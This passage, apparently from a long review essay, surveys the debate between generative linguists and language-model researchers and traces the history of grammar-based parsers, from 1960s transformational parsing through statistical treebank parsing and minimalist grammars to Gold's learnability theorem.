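The tests can also be easier than they look. Kodner and colleagues found that in two thirds of the subject–verb agreement items in BLiMP, a widely used set of paired sentences, the subject is right next to the verb. Most of the others resemble "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", which a model can get right by making the verb agree with the first noun. "The keys to the cabinet are" has the same weakness. "Beside the cabinets the key to the doors is rusting" would be a better test, because the first noun and the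 noun nearest the verb are both plural, and only the sentence's structure shows that the verb should be "is".

They add that without linguistics, nobody would know what to test. English speakers accept "I think she loves herself" and reject "I think she loves myself". Chomsky explained this in 1981 with the principle that a word like "herself" must refer to the closest eligible noun in the structure, and the makers of the test sets borrowed it from him. This is a good argument for keeping linguists, but we can't tell from it whether children are born with the principle.

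*The Generative enterprise is alive* (Fong, 2024) gives an example of what a theory in Chomsky's tradition can explain. In "The bombing of the cities was criminal", the verb agrees with "bombing", although "cities" is closer. Fong derives this from an operation called Minimal Search, which starts at the top of a phrase, takes the first suitable item and stops. The search finds "bombing" first because "cities" is further down in the phrase, inside "of the cities".

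The same operation explains why an adverb can skip a nearer verb inside the subject, as in Chomsky's "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", where "instinctively" modifies "swim". It also allows for the ambiguity in "The mechanic who fixed the car carefully packed his tools". "Carefully" can belong to either verb phrase, and the search finds a different verb in each, so either the fixing or the packing may have been careful.

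Fong asked ChatGPT about the mechanic and found its answers worse than a person's, even after a hint. It also answered "Are eagles that swimming fly?" without pointing out the error in the question. Fong asked only a few questions of an early version, and Kodner and colleagues themselves say that one network's failure cannot rule out networks in general. Fong's explanation is the more lasting part of the reply, because even a model that handled every such sentence correctly would leave open why languages use structure here when counting words would be simpler.

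### Whether learning needs limits

Kodner and colleagues also appeal to the mathematical theory of learning. A theorist specifies which languages a learner must be able to learn, what examples it receives, and how much time and data it may use. Relaxing one of these conditions usually requires tightening another. Piantadosi had cited a 2007 proof by Chater and Vitányi that an ideal learner can learn, from examples alone, any language a computer can generate. Kodner and colleagues reply that this learner performs calculations no actual computer could complete. They think a practical learner without limits is about as likely as a perpetual-motion machine.

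Piantadosi answers that choosing among many grammars does not always require much data. Each bit of information can eliminate half the candidates, so 20 bits are enough to pick one grammar out of a million. But an example helps only if the candidates make different predictions about it, and a thousand simple questions like "Can eagles fly?" would not distinguish the rule about phrases from the alternatives.

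Both sides accept that learners need biases. Piantadosi calls language models only "relatively unconstrained" and expects that better-chosen biases might let them learn from less text. Kodner and colleagues ask what those biases would be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". Piantadosi finds this suggestion absurd, since nobody would say that Chomsky had been right all along just because one type of neural network outperforms another. To him, it matters whether the bias is innate, specific to language and of the form Chomsky proposed. A learner could prefer nearby words or simple patterns without having a built-in grammar.

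The linguist Roni Katzir replied with patterns that seem to hold in every known language. To check whether every boy smokes, one need only look at the boys, and words such as "some" and "most" work the same way. No known language has a word of this kind, say "blick", where "Blick boys smoke" means there are more boys than smokers. The verb "outnumber" expresses this meaning, so it is not hard to grasp, and the lack of such a word needs another explanation. Piantadosi answers that this pattern and others may come from more general facts about learning and memory, and that nobody has compared the explanations rigorously enough to attribute any of these patterns to innate grammar.

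### Chesi's criticism from within

In November 2013, a group of leading generative linguists met in Pavia to list the main open problems in syntax, modelled on David Hilbert's 1900 list for mathematicians. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, recalls that after 16 talks they could not produce one. Nearly every problem came with a proposed solution, but the assumptions behind one solution often contradicted those behind another.

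Chesi, who helped organise the meeting, calls Piantadosi's attack ruthless and says that generative linguists deserve it. He wants them to state their theories completely enough to run as programs and to test them on the same set of sentences. He also rejects the usual excuse that a theory of competence doesn't have to run. Minimalists claim that grammar is computationally efficient, but nobody can check that claim until the procedure is written down and its steps can be counted.

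Chesi does not conclude that the best-performing system is the best theory. Someone looking for the most efficient way to move a body from one place to another would invent the wheel, but would learn little about legs or how people climb stairs. In a closing reply to his commentators, he wrote that the success of language models does not refute generative linguistics and even supports some of its central intuitions (Chesi, 2025).

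### Sutton's bitter lesson

Engineers have a separate reason for leaving grammar out. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton reviewed decades of AI research and found the same pattern in several fields. Researchers built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but then progress slowed and a general method that could use more computing power did better. In chess and Go, the winning methods were search and learning. In speech recognition, statistical systems beat those built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers had put so much of their own understanding into the losing programs.

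He advised researchers to build in ways of finding patterns but to leave out the patterns that people have already found. The image-recognition networks he praised have a built-in assumption that a shape is the same shape wherever it appears in a picture. A hand-written grammar of English, however, is clearly a set of patterns that people have already found.

Sutton's lesson is a generalisation from past cases, and it holds only while computing power and data keep growing, which they don't for a child. Kodner and colleagues use the same history to argue against the models' relevance to children. BERT, a Google model from 2018, trained on 3.3 billion words and word pieces, and GPT-3, from 2020, trained on 300 billion. Sutton attributes success to this growth, but Kodner and colleagues see it as a reason to doubt that people learn this way.

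Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a reason why written rules might fail however carefully people write them. He said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago" (quoted in Futrell and Mahowald, 2026, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*). The argument is weaker for grammar than for vision, because linguists do have a short rule for English yes-or-no questions that works on sentences of any length. The argument applies better to word meanings and knowledge of the world, which a machine also needs to hold a conversation.

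### Positions in between

Futrell and Mahowald think linguists should neither ignore language models nor give up their own theories for them. In their view, linguistics still offers the best description of what speakers know, while the models are working examples of how a system can learn much of that knowledge from use. They compare formal grammar to Mendel's laws of inheritance, which biologists kept and understood better after discovering the structure of DNA.

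Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, reject even this and call the models "useless for linguistics". They see nothing new in calculating probabilities over strings, which the mathematician Andrei Markov did in 1913 with the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They argue that human language consists of nested structures that the mind builds and that determine meaning, and that children go through stages of using structures they have never heard from adults. They also point out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, while one company's 100,000 processors need 70 million watts.

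Futrell and Mahowald reply that the conclusion could be false even if all of this is true. Children hear a stream of sound, but nobody infers from this that they can represent only sounds. A probabilistic phrase-structure grammar assigns probabilities to strings and also builds nested structures. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network has learned such structures, because knowing that it was trained on strings doesn't settle the question. This answers the argument about strings but not the one about children's development. The electricity figures show that brains are efficient, but not whether a network represents phrases.

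Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, raises a subtler doubt in *Are language models models?* He accepts language models as tools for research but not as models of the mind. If aliens learned our languages by reading everything ever written, he asks, why should we expect their brains to work like ours? Futrell and Mahowald respond by comparing dolphins, which find prey by echoes, with sharks, which sense its electric field. A dolphin scientist who could examine a shark would still learn which parts of the dolphin's method are necessary for finding prey and which are peculiar to dolphins.

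Portelance and Jasbi think language models can be useful within Chomsky's own programme. In 1957 Chomsky thought it unrealistic to expect a "discovery procedure", a method for deriving the grammar behind a collection of sentences, so linguists mostly compared grammars they had written themselves. Portelance and Jasbi argue that training a network is such a procedure. But nobody can yet extract a full grammar from an ordinary language model, so they favour a less common type of network that learns human-readable phrase-structure rules with probabilities.

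They also propose using neural networks to narrow down which parts of grammar are innate, in keeping with the Minimalist Program. If a network with no built-in linguistic knowledge learns some part of grammar from realistic data, that part does not have to be innate. Whatever it repeatedly fails to learn becomes a candidate for being innate. The failures are harder to interpret than the successes, because a network may also fail for lack of some general ability that children have.

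Training can build a generative theory into a network. *Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes how McCoy and his colleagues trained a network on many invented languages that obeyed a generative theory of syllables. The network could then learn a new language of that kind from 100 examples, where an ordinary network needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only from far more data. Syllables are much simpler than sentences, but the experiment shows that a built-in bias doesn't have to be written as rules.

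Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of purely neural AI, wants machines that combine learned and symbolic parts. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. When given 1111, it tended to answer 1110. Each digit of the answer had its own weights, and those for the last digit had been trained only to produce 0. A program with the rule "output *x*" copies any number, because *x* is a variable that can stand for any of them.

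The network's answer fitted its examples as well as 1111 did. The network had a different bias from a person's, and newer networks need not share that bias because they use the same weights at every position in a text. More broadly, Marcus proposes using networks for perception and learning, and a symbolic component for storing facts and reasoning with them. Such a hybrid need not contain a generative grammar, since the symbolic component could be a database or a calculator. The programs that beat the best Go players combined a trained network with a human-written search procedure, so Marcus can count them as hybrids and Sutton can count them as a success for search and learning.

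### Where the sides disagree

Most of these writers agree that language has nested structure and that every learner has biases, but they disagree on four questions that evidence could help answer.

**Can people write a rule system that covers a whole language?** Fong lists several large programs built on syntactic theories, including his own, but concedes that the theories have gaps, so such programs can't grow very large unless their makers add rules that no theory supplies. He expects better theories to close the gaps. Piantadosi suspects that language may be like the stock market, which has no accurate description short enough for a person to grasp.

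**How much data does a learner need for grammar?** Kodner and colleagues estimate that children hear at most about ten million words a year. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argue that generative theory still explains how children's learning progresses better than language models do. Piantadosi replies that most of a model's training text probably goes towards learning meanings and facts, which children also learn by looking and touching. The total size of the training text is therefore weak evidence of how much data grammar requires, and researchers have to train models on child-sized amounts to find out.

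Bolhuis and colleagues argue that a good model of human learning must fail on impossible languages, because they hold that children cannot acquire rules based on word order alone. Futrell and Mahowald think it is enough for such languages to be harder for a model to learn, and they doubt that people fail on them completely. Piantadosi finds it ironic that generative linguists, who used to argue that learning from data could not work, now object that it works too well.

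**Does reasoning need explicit rules?** Marcus thinks reliable reasoning needs variables and operations on them. Piantadosi wrote in 2023 that language models were much better at grammar than at reasoning, and took this as a sign that the two are separate. If he is right, neither fluency learned from text nor a built-in grammar is enough for reasoning. A network might still learn to reason through other training, and any rules it used would then be in its weights.

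## What happened when programs were built on generative grammar

Programmers have been building generative grammars into programs since the early 1960s. These programs test one premise of the argument for grammar-based AI, which is that engineers can write down the procedure behind a speaker's knowledge of language and run it. Most were parsers, which recover the structure of a given sentence. A parser starts with only the words, so it has to work backward through the grammar.

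### Running transformations backwards

The most direct way to parse with a generative grammar is to generate sentences until one matches the input, then take the steps that produced it as the analysis. G. H. Matthews, a linguist at MIT, proposed this under the name "analysis by synthesis", and others added shortcuts. For example, if the input ended in a question mark, the program could skip every derivation that lacked the question transformation. Kuno (1965), in *A System for Transformational Analysis*, still thought the method far from practical because it would have to generate an "astronomical number of sentences". Even the small grammar that produced "the man hit the ball", with its two nouns and two verbs, allows 8 sentences without "if" or "either", 128 with one such word, 4,096 with two and 163,840 with three.

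Stanley Petrick and a team at the MITRE Corporation independently found a better method, which starts from the words and undoes the transformations. Petrick described his version in his MIT doctoral thesis, *A recognition procedure for transformational grammars* (1965). The MITRE team developed theirs under contract to the US Air Force.

Undoing a transformation is harder than applying one. To turn "The food was eaten by the man" back into its active form, a program must already know which words make up the two noun phrases. The MITRE program therefore worked in five steps:

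1. Look up every category each word can have.
2. Use a loose phrase-structure grammar to find every structure the finished sentence might have.
3. Undo the transformations in each of those structures.
4. Discard any result that the real grammar's phrase-structure rules could not have produced.
5. Apply the transformations forwards again, and check that they lead back to the structure found in step 2.

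The grammar in step 2 is loose because it has to allow every phrase that a transformation might leave behind, without checking that the phrases belong together. Kuno explains that this grammar accepts some strings that are not sentences and assigns wrong structures to some actual sentences.

"Can the airplane fly?" came out of step 2 with twelve structures, according to Walker (1966), in *Recent Developments in the MITRE Syntactic Analysis Procedure*. Some treat "can" as a metal container, and others treat "fly" as an insect. Longer sentences were much worse:

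| Sentence | Candidate structures | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| The general that Johnson met in Washington had traveled eight-thousand miles | 144 | about 10 seconds |
| A 17-word sentence that begins "The airplane that was seen by the general that met Joyce" | 572 | about 38 seconds |

These times cover only the search for candidates, before the program had undone any transformations. The 572 structures would have had about 57,200 nodes if written out separately. The program stored shared parts only once, which reduced the total to about 3,150 and let the structures fit in the computer's memory. But steps 3 to 5 still had to process every candidate, and most were spurious. Walker's team added rules to reject bad candidates early. One rule rejected any structure that began with two noun phrases in a row, which can happen inside a relative clause but not at the start of a sentence.

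Kuno proposed to avoid reversing transformations by attaching a history to each phrase-structure rule. In the transformational grammars of the time, "I met a young prince" came from a structure with a second sentence, "the prince was young", embedded in the first. The rule for an article, an adjective and a noun would record that origin, so a parser using the rule could write down the underlying structure at once. Kuno had an experimental program and a small sample grammar, but did not yet know whether such rules could be derived mechanically from a full transformational grammar.

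In 1973 the mathematical linguists Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie proved that transformational grammars of the kind in *Aspects* can generate every computably enumerable language, so slow computers were not the only difficulty. A language is computably enumerable if some program can list all its sentences, even if no program can always recognise a string that isn't one. The problem comes from transformations that delete words. A three-word sentence could come from a derivation that produced millions of words and deleted all but three, so the length of a sentence does not limit how far a parser has to search. If the string is not a sentence, the parser might search for ever.

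A particular grammar may be manageable, so the theorem does not imply that English is impossible to parse. Petrick and the MITRE team restricted their grammars to keep them manageable, but the theory did not supply those restrictions. The theory also failed at one of its own aims, because a Universal Grammar that allows every language that a set of rules could generate does not specify which strings of words can make up a human language.

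### Question answering, blocks and principles

William Woods's augmented transition network finds a sentence's underlying structure without a separate stage of reverse transformations. It resembles a finite-state machine with two additions. A network can call another network, such as one that finds noun phrases, and resume when that one has finished. It can also store phrases in labelled slots and move them later, which lets it undo a passive while reading from left to right. In "The food was eaten by the man", it first stores "the food" as the subject. When it reaches "was eaten", it moves "the food" to the object slot, and "the man" then fills the empty subject slot.

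Woods and his colleagues at the company Bolt Beranek and Newman used such a network in LUNAR, which answered questions about the chemistry of the Apollo moon rocks. A typical question was "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high alkali rocks?" At a conference in Houston in 1971, geologists put 111 requests to it. LUNAR handled 78% of them correctly, and would have handled about 90% if small mistakes such as wrong dictionary entries had been corrected.

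LUNAR's result was the best in that period for a program close to Chomsky's theory, and it came from real users. But the geologists asked about a single database, so most words had only one relevant meaning, and the program could turn each question into a search of the same tables. LUNAR was fast because Woods wrote a sensible network. The formalism did not guarantee speed, since unrestricted augmented networks are as powerful as the grammars in Peters and Ritchie's theorem.

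The most famous program of those years, SHRDLU, used a grammar based on the work of the British linguist Michael Halliday, not Chomsky's. That grammar classifies phrases by the choices a speaker makes, such as asking or commanding. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1971, and it moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. Oregon State University's *Exploration 2.2*, a course page on the history of the field, describes how a user could type "Pick up the red block" and the program could ask which one.

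SHRDLU could also use its knowledge of the blocks to interpret a sentence. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" may refer to a pyramid that is already on a block, or to a block that is already in the box. SHRDLU checked whether there was a blue pyramid on a block and chose accordingly. The method worked because SHRDLU had a complete record of its tiny world.

Mitchell Marcus (not the Gary Marcus who proposes hybrid AI) stayed closer to Chomsky. Most parsers try one analysis, discover that it fails, and go back. Marcus's parser, which he described in a 1980 book, never undid a decision. It could instead wait until it had looked at up to three phrases. Consider two sentences that start alike:

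- Have the students who missed the exam take it today.
- Have the students who missed the exam taken it today?

A sentence that begins with "have" and a noun phrase can be a command or a question, depending on whether the next verb is "take" or "taken". In Marcus's examples, that verb comes six words after "have" and its article. His parser counted phrases rather than words, so the verb was only the third item, however long the noun phrase was. The parser failed on "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell. Most people also fail on it at first, so Marcus counted this as evidence for his design. He also argued that the design explained some of Chomsky's limits on movement. But a parser that must commit to one structure needs a way to pick the right one, and for many sentences syntax does not provide it.

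By the 1980s Chomsky had replaced detailed transformations with general principles, and people building parsers did the same. Sandiway Fong's 1991 MIT thesis describes a parser with no rule for the passive or for questions. It uses a broad phrase-structure grammar to generate candidate structures, then removes those that violate the principles. One principle requires every noun phrase to have a role, such as the one who eats or the thing eaten, and another limits what "herself" can refer to. Changing a few settings adapts the parser to another language. Fong regards this parser and a 2019 system he wrote with Jason Ginsburg as perhaps the most extensive working ones in Chomsky's tradition. Their test sentences came mainly from the linguistics literature, where each example illustrates a point of theory, so they test the principles well but are a poor guide to how a parser would perform on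 newspaper text.

### How many structures one sentence can have

Newspapers are hard mainly because of ambiguity that readers never notice. "Watched the boy with a telescope" has two structures, since the telescope may belong to the watching or to the boy. Another phrase makes five:

| Watched the boy in the park with a telescope | "In the park" goes with | "With a telescope" goes with |
|---|---|---|
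| The watching was in the park and used a telescope | watched | watched |
| The watching was in a park that has a telescope | watched | park |
| The boy was in the park, and the watcher used a telescope | boy | watched |
| The boy was in the park and had a telescope | boy | boy |
| The boy was in a park that has a telescope | boy | park |

The sixth combination, in which "in the park" goes with "watched" and "with a telescope" goes with "boy", is impossible because "in the park" would split the phrase about the boy.

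A simple rule gives the number for longer sentences. At the start, two words can take a phrase, the verb and its object. If a new phrase attaches to the verb, the object is closed off, and the next phrase can attach to the verb or to the noun just added, which makes two options. If it attaches to the object, all three stay open. Two phrases therefore have 2 + 3 = 5 structures. Continuing from each of these cases gives 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 14 for three phrases. For *n* phrases, the number is

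(2*n* + 2)! / ((*n* + 1)! × (*n* + 2)!)

where the exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one. Eight phrases have 4,862 structures. Kenneth Church and Ramesh Patil, then at MIT, drew attention to this pattern in 1982. Eight such phrases in a row are rare, but "and", relative clauses and strings of nouns multiply structures in a similar way, and a long newspaper sentence usually contains several of these.

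A program can store this many structures easily. With eight phrases, there are only 44 possible links between a phrase and the word it belongs to, and each of the 4,862 structures is a selection from those 44. The program can record each link once, as MITRE's did with shared parts. Choosing the structure the writer meant is harder, because the grammar provides no basis for the choice. "Watched the boy with a telescope" and "watched the boy with a kite" contain the same kinds of phrase in the same order, but readers interpret them differently because they know what people do with telescopes and kites.

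### The turn to statistics

Engineers at IBM dealt with such choices by estimating probabilities. From 1972, Frederick Jelinek's group treated speech recognition as a search for the most probable words given a sound:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(words) × P(sound | words)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". "Two tickets" and "too tickets" sound the same, so P(sound | words) cannot distinguish them. P(words) can, because "two tickets" is far more common in text. IBM estimated P(words) from counts of three-word sequences. Chomsky had rejected this kind of model in the 1950s as a description of English, but IBM only needed a model that usually assigned higher probabilities to what people say.

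The same group then applied the formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French, to learn which words tend to be translations of each other. In an experiment they reported in 1990, a model trained on about 117,000 pairs of sentences produced acceptable translations for 48% of 73 new French sentences. The score was modest, but the program contained no grammar of either language, and IBM could improve it by training it on more text.

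Other researchers kept phrase-structure rules and attached probabilities to them. They estimated the probabilities from a treebank, a collection of sentences whose structures people have marked by hand. In Oregon State University's example, a treebank has 1,000 verb phrases, and 200 of them consist of a smaller verb phrase and a prepositional phrase, so the rule VP → VP PP has a probability of 0.2. The probabilities help pick the intended reading of "Book the dinner flight", which a grammar may also allow to mean "book a flight on behalf of the dinner". That second reading needs a verb with two objects, which is rare, so it is less probable.

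A model with probabilities only for its rules still handles the telescope and the kite the same way. To do better, it has to take account of particular words. In 1994, researchers at IBM measured how much this helps, using phrases from *The Wall Street Journal* that could go with either a verb or its object. Always choosing the object was right 59% of the time, and their statistical model was right about 82% of the time. People were right 88% of the time when they saw only the four main words and 93% when they saw the whole sentence, so much of the information a reader needs is evidently in those four words.

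A 1993 IBM experiment comes closest to separating the effect of a grammar from the effect of the method used to choose among the structures it allows. Ezra Black, Jelinek and colleagues tested two such methods with the same broad grammar, written by a linguist. With simple rule probabilities, the parser got 60% of test sentences right. With a richer statistical model that looked at words and at earlier decisions in the parse, it got 75%. Because the grammar was the same in both tests, all the improvement came from the richer model.

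Mitchell Marcus, whose own parser had used no probabilities, led the Penn Treebank project, which made grammars with learned probabilities standard. The treebank contains about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* text marked with grammatical structure. According to Oregon State University, these grammars dominated language processing from the mid-1990s until neural networks overtook them in the mid-2010s. This history fits Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that make use of more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge.

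Fong objects that treebanks also changed what counted as success. A program's score depends on how many of its phrases match those marked in the treebank, averaged over newspaper sentences, so a construction that newspapers seldom use hardly affects the score. Linguists care about rare constructions because these separate one theory from another. Fong tried several statistical parsers on "The mechanic who fixed the car carefully packed his tools". Of two Stanford parsers trained on similar data, one attached "carefully" to "fixed" and the other attached it to "packed". An older Stanford parser gave its five top-ranked analyses almost the same probability. The Berkeley Neural Parser analysed the ungrammatical "Are eagles that swimming fly?" as an ordinary question.

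A parser that always finds a best structure is useful on messy text, but it does not distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, as a grammar meant to contain "all and only" the sentences of English should. A machine that has to talk with people probably needs to cope with faulty questions more than it needs to reject them.

### Minimalist grammars

Linguists answered Peters and Ritchie by making grammars less powerful. In 1997 Edward Stabler published a formal version of Chomsky's Minimalist Program, called minimalist grammar, that a computer can parse in a reasonable time. It has no rules for particular constructions. Each word carries a list of features, and two items can merge only if their features match. The phrase "what you wrote" needs four entries:

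| Item | Features | Meaning of the features |
|---|---|---|
| wrote | =D =D V | needs a noun phrase, then another, and is then a verb phrase |
| what | D −wh | is a noun phrase that has to move to a question position |
| you | D | is a noun phrase |
| Comp (silent) | =V +wh C | needs a verb phrase, attracts a −wh item, and is then a clause |

"Wrote" merges with "what", and =D and D cancel. "What" still has −wh, which is cancelled later. "Wrote" then merges with "you", and Comp merges with the result. Finally, +wh attracts "what" to the front and cancels its −wh. Only C is left, so the phrase is a complete clause. If another feature remained, as in "you wrote" without an object, the grammar would reject the string.

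Stabler added the condition that only one item at a time may be waiting for each kind of movement. This limits how many waiting items a parser must track, however long the sentence is. Jens Michaelis, Henk Harkema and others showed that these grammars can describe some patterns that phrase-structure grammars cannot, but that a computer can still parse sentences with any of them in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sentence's length. If that power were six, doubling the length would multiply the time by at most 64. That is slow, but the parser always finishes, which was not guaranteed with the grammars of the 1960s. The time limit covers finding all of a sentence's possible structures, stored so that they share common parts, but not choosing among them.

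Researchers later built working parsers. *A Sound and Complete Left-Corner Parsing for Minimalist Grammars* (Stanojević and Stabler, 2018) presents one that starts building a phrase once it has found the first part, then predicts the rest. "Sound and complete" means that it finds every analysis the grammar allows and no others. *Parsing as Deduction Revisited* (Indurkhya, 2022) presents a parser that uses an automatic theorem prover. This parser receives a partial description of the sentence's meaning along with the words, which makes its task easier than parsing from text alone.

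The most ambitious attempt combined Stabler's grammar with a neural network. In 2019 John Torr and colleagues at Edinburgh applied a minimalist grammar to ordinary newspaper text for the first time. They converted part of the Penn Treebank into minimalist derivations and trained a network on these to predict each word's features in context. The grammar then combined the words. Parsing time typically grew with about the cube of the sentence's length, though the worst case was much slower. So a grammar in Chomsky's tradition can cover real text, at least when a trained network predicts each word's features.

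Grammarians outside that tradition had built a grammar with broad coverage earlier. Dan Flickinger and others began the English Resource Grammar at Stanford in the early 1990s. It is a large set of hand-written rules and word entries, without transformations, that can analyse most sentences in newspaper text. It took decades of work and also uses a statistical model to rank its analyses. Fong counts the work of the consortium behind it among the substantial implementations of syntactic theory. The grammar is the best evidence that people can write down most of the grammar of a language.

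Building a rule-based parser from scratch is still difficult. Hussein (2026), in *We can still parse using syntactic rules*, tested a new one on twelve collections of text. On average, it linked 53.8% of words to the right governing word, such as linking "ball" to "hit" in "hit the ball". Trained parsers often exceed 90% on English.

### A parser for the Strong Minimalist Thesis

Some linguists want a biologically plausible parser, even if it covers less. In *Towards a Biologically-Plausible Computational Model of Human Language Cognition* (2024), Alers-Valentín and Fong described a program that builds structure with Merge and a few related operations. They ruled out the efficient methods that computer scientists use for phrase-structure grammars, including those used in Fong's 1991 parser. On Chomsky's account, Merge appeared recently in human evolution, and they argue that a separate parsing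 mechanism has not had time to evolve as well.

The program starts from a workspace, a list of the items it may merge. For "The man from the city saw Mary", the list is roughly

Mary, see, [man, [city, the, from], the], past tense

where the brackets mark parts to build separately. The program merges "see" with "Mary", builds "the man from the city", and adds it as the subject. A parse succeeds when everything has merged into one object.

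The brackets and the order already contain much of the answer. If "Mary" and "the man from the city" changed places, the same procedure would produce "Mary saw the man from the city". In the 2024 version, the researchers wrote these starting lists by hand. They admitted the problem, asking how anyone could "(magically) come up with a correct" workspace without first doing the parsing. They proposed activating every workspace that the words allow, running Merge on each, and keeping the results whose output matches what the listener heard.

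This is again analysis by synthesis, which Kuno thought impracticable in 1965. It is much more likely to work here because the words of the sentence limit what goes into the workspaces. The later version of the program takes a plain list of words and builds the workspaces itself.

On the project's page, Fong lists several dozen test sentences in English, many with Spanish counterparts. They include simple statements, passives, questions, relative clauses and several of Chomsky's best-known examples. The English sentences run with either a small hand-written dictionary or WordNet, a large public database of English words. In each cell below, the number for the hand-written dictionary comes before the one for WordNet:

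| Sentence | Starting workspaces | Analyses found |
|---|---|---|
| They are flying planes | 7 / 24 | 2 / 2 |
| Can eagles that fly swim? | 8 / 56 | 1 / 1 |
| Are eagles that swimming fly? | 16 / 144 | 0 / 0 |
| Colorless green ideas sleep furiously | 2 / 12 | 1 / 1 |
| Furiously sleep ideas green colorless | 2 / 12 | 0 / 0 |
| The old man the boat | 2 / 18 | 0 / 1 |
| The food is eating by the man | 3 / 7 | 0 / 1 |

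Most of these results are right, including two analyses for the ambiguous sentence about planes and none for the ungrammatical question that the Berkeley parser accepted. With the hand-written dictionary, the program gives the wrong answer for "The old man the boat", which is a grammatical sentence about old people who crew a boat. With WordNet, it gives the wrong answer for "The food is eating by the man", because WordNet lists "eating" as a noun and the program parses the sentence like "They are planes".

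The larger dictionary also makes the possibilities multiply again. With WordNet, "I like the old corridor" has 8 starting workspaces. A second adjective raises the number to 32 and a third to 128, though each sentence has only one analysis. If every further adjective also multiplied the number by four, six adjectives would give 8,192. Fong aims to show that general limits on computation can keep such growth under control, but in these examples they do not yet do so for a dictionary of realistic size.

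The tests are demonstrations on sentences that the program's makers chose, many from the papers whose theory it implements. They show that part of the theory is precise enough to run, which is an answer to the complaint that nobody can test it. They don't measure how well the parser would handle unfamiliar text. The project page describes the program as "Still in the debugging phase". A 43-page paper on how it handles ambiguity is due on 17 December 2026, according to Fong's home page.

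The University of Puerto Rico Mayagüez's *NLP* describes a more ambitious plan for a wider system that would join the parser to a neural dictionary, find every ambiguity in a sentence, and learn the words and settings of any language from small amounts of text. A related program, the Asymmetry-Recovering Parser, focuses on unpronounced elements. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Natural Language Processing in Emergent Technologies*, Di Sciullo (2025) shows its analysis of "John wants to study", which includes an unpronounced subject for "study", identified with John, and an unpronounced object for whatever he studies. A listener has to understand both, but a parser that marks only the visible words would miss them.

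### Engineering failures and the theory

Defenders of generative grammar can reply that this record does not test the theory. Chomsky said in the 1960s that a grammar is not a model of a speaker or hearer, so a parser may be slow or unreliable only because it applies good rules with a bad procedure. Fong's *LING 696G*, a university course in autumn 2026, presents the new parser as a model of what speakers know. The parser contains no probabilities because, in Fong's view, that knowledge contains none. On this view, a program succeeds if it finds both meanings of "They are flying planes", even if it does not choose between them.

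The reply excuses some failures but not others. Small memories and slow processors were engineering problems that have since been solved. Ambiguity is not a fault in the theory either, since a grammar should not be expected to include facts about things like telescopes. But Peters and Ritchie's theorem showed that the theory itself had a problem that better programming could not have fixed, because the formalism of the day put no effective limit on possible languages. Stabler's grammars removed this problem by changing the formalism.

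The theory is at least partly to blame for limited coverage, because the gaps that Fong concedes in it limit how far a faithful system can grow. The English Resource Grammar suggests that broad coverage is possible if people are willing to describe constructions that no deeper principle yet explains. Chomsky has never regarded such description as the goal, but an engineer would still need it, because a language system has to handle sentences whether or not their structure is theoretically interesting.

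Fong's lecture also quotes Futrell and Mahowald's observation that scientific theories have rarely been as disconnected from the matching technology as generative linguistics is from language models. This need not be a problem for a linguist who wants to explain the human mind, but it is more serious for anyone who expects the theory to produce a thinking machine. The parsers that worked on open text all used statistics, and those that didn't use statistics worked on a database of rocks, a table of blocks or a list of chosen sentences. Even a perfect parser would only have recovered what a sentence means. LUNAR could answer a geologist's questions because it also had the measurements, and SHRDLU could find the pyramid because it had a record of where the blocks were. This knowledge didn't come from the grammar, and a machine such as NoME would need its own source of it.

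## Can grammar be learned from the data a child gets?

Linguists needed decades to write the English Resource Grammar. Children know most of the grammar of their language by about the age of five, without anyone writing it down for them. Chomsky argued from the poverty of the stimulus that they need an inborn bias towards rules about phrases to learn it. Mathematicians have worked out what some idealised learners can and cannot learn from sentences alone. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on about as many words as a child hears and tested which rules the networks learn.

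### Gold's theorem

Norvig's answer to Gold's theorem of 1967 was that children do not face Gold's task. In that task, the learner knows in advance which languages are possible and names one of them after each sentence. It succeeds if it eventually names the right one and never changes its answer again. Gold made three assumptions about the task:

- The learner hears only sentences of the language, and nobody ever tells it that a string is ungrammatical.
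- It has to identify the language exactly, down to the last sentence.
- The sentences can come in any order, with any number of repeats, as long as each one occurs eventually.

Gold proved that under these conditions no strategy works for every language in a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The languages that phrase-structure grammars can describe form such a collection.

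A family of tiny languages shows why. In the first, speakers can say only "It is old" and "It is very old". The second adds "It is very very old", the third allows three "verys", and so on. One further language allows any number. Suppose a learner can identify every language with a limit. An adversary repeats the first two sentences until the learner names the first language, which it must eventually do because it may never hear any others. The adversary then adds "It is very very old" and repeats all three sentences until the learner names the second language, and so on for ever. Every sentence of the unlimited language occurs, but the learner never stops changing its answer. A learner that can identify all the limited languages therefore fails on the unlimited one.

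The theorem implies that a learner needs some restriction on the languages it considers or on the sentences it receives. The restriction does not have to concern grammar, and a limit on memory is enough. If a brain has room only for grammars up to a certain length, there are finitely many candidate languages, and the learner can always succeed by choosing one that fits every sentence it has heard and contains no smaller candidate that also fits. Sooner or later, it will have heard enough sentences to rule out every candidate that lacks part of the language. The remaining candidates all contain the whole language, so the smallest is the right one.

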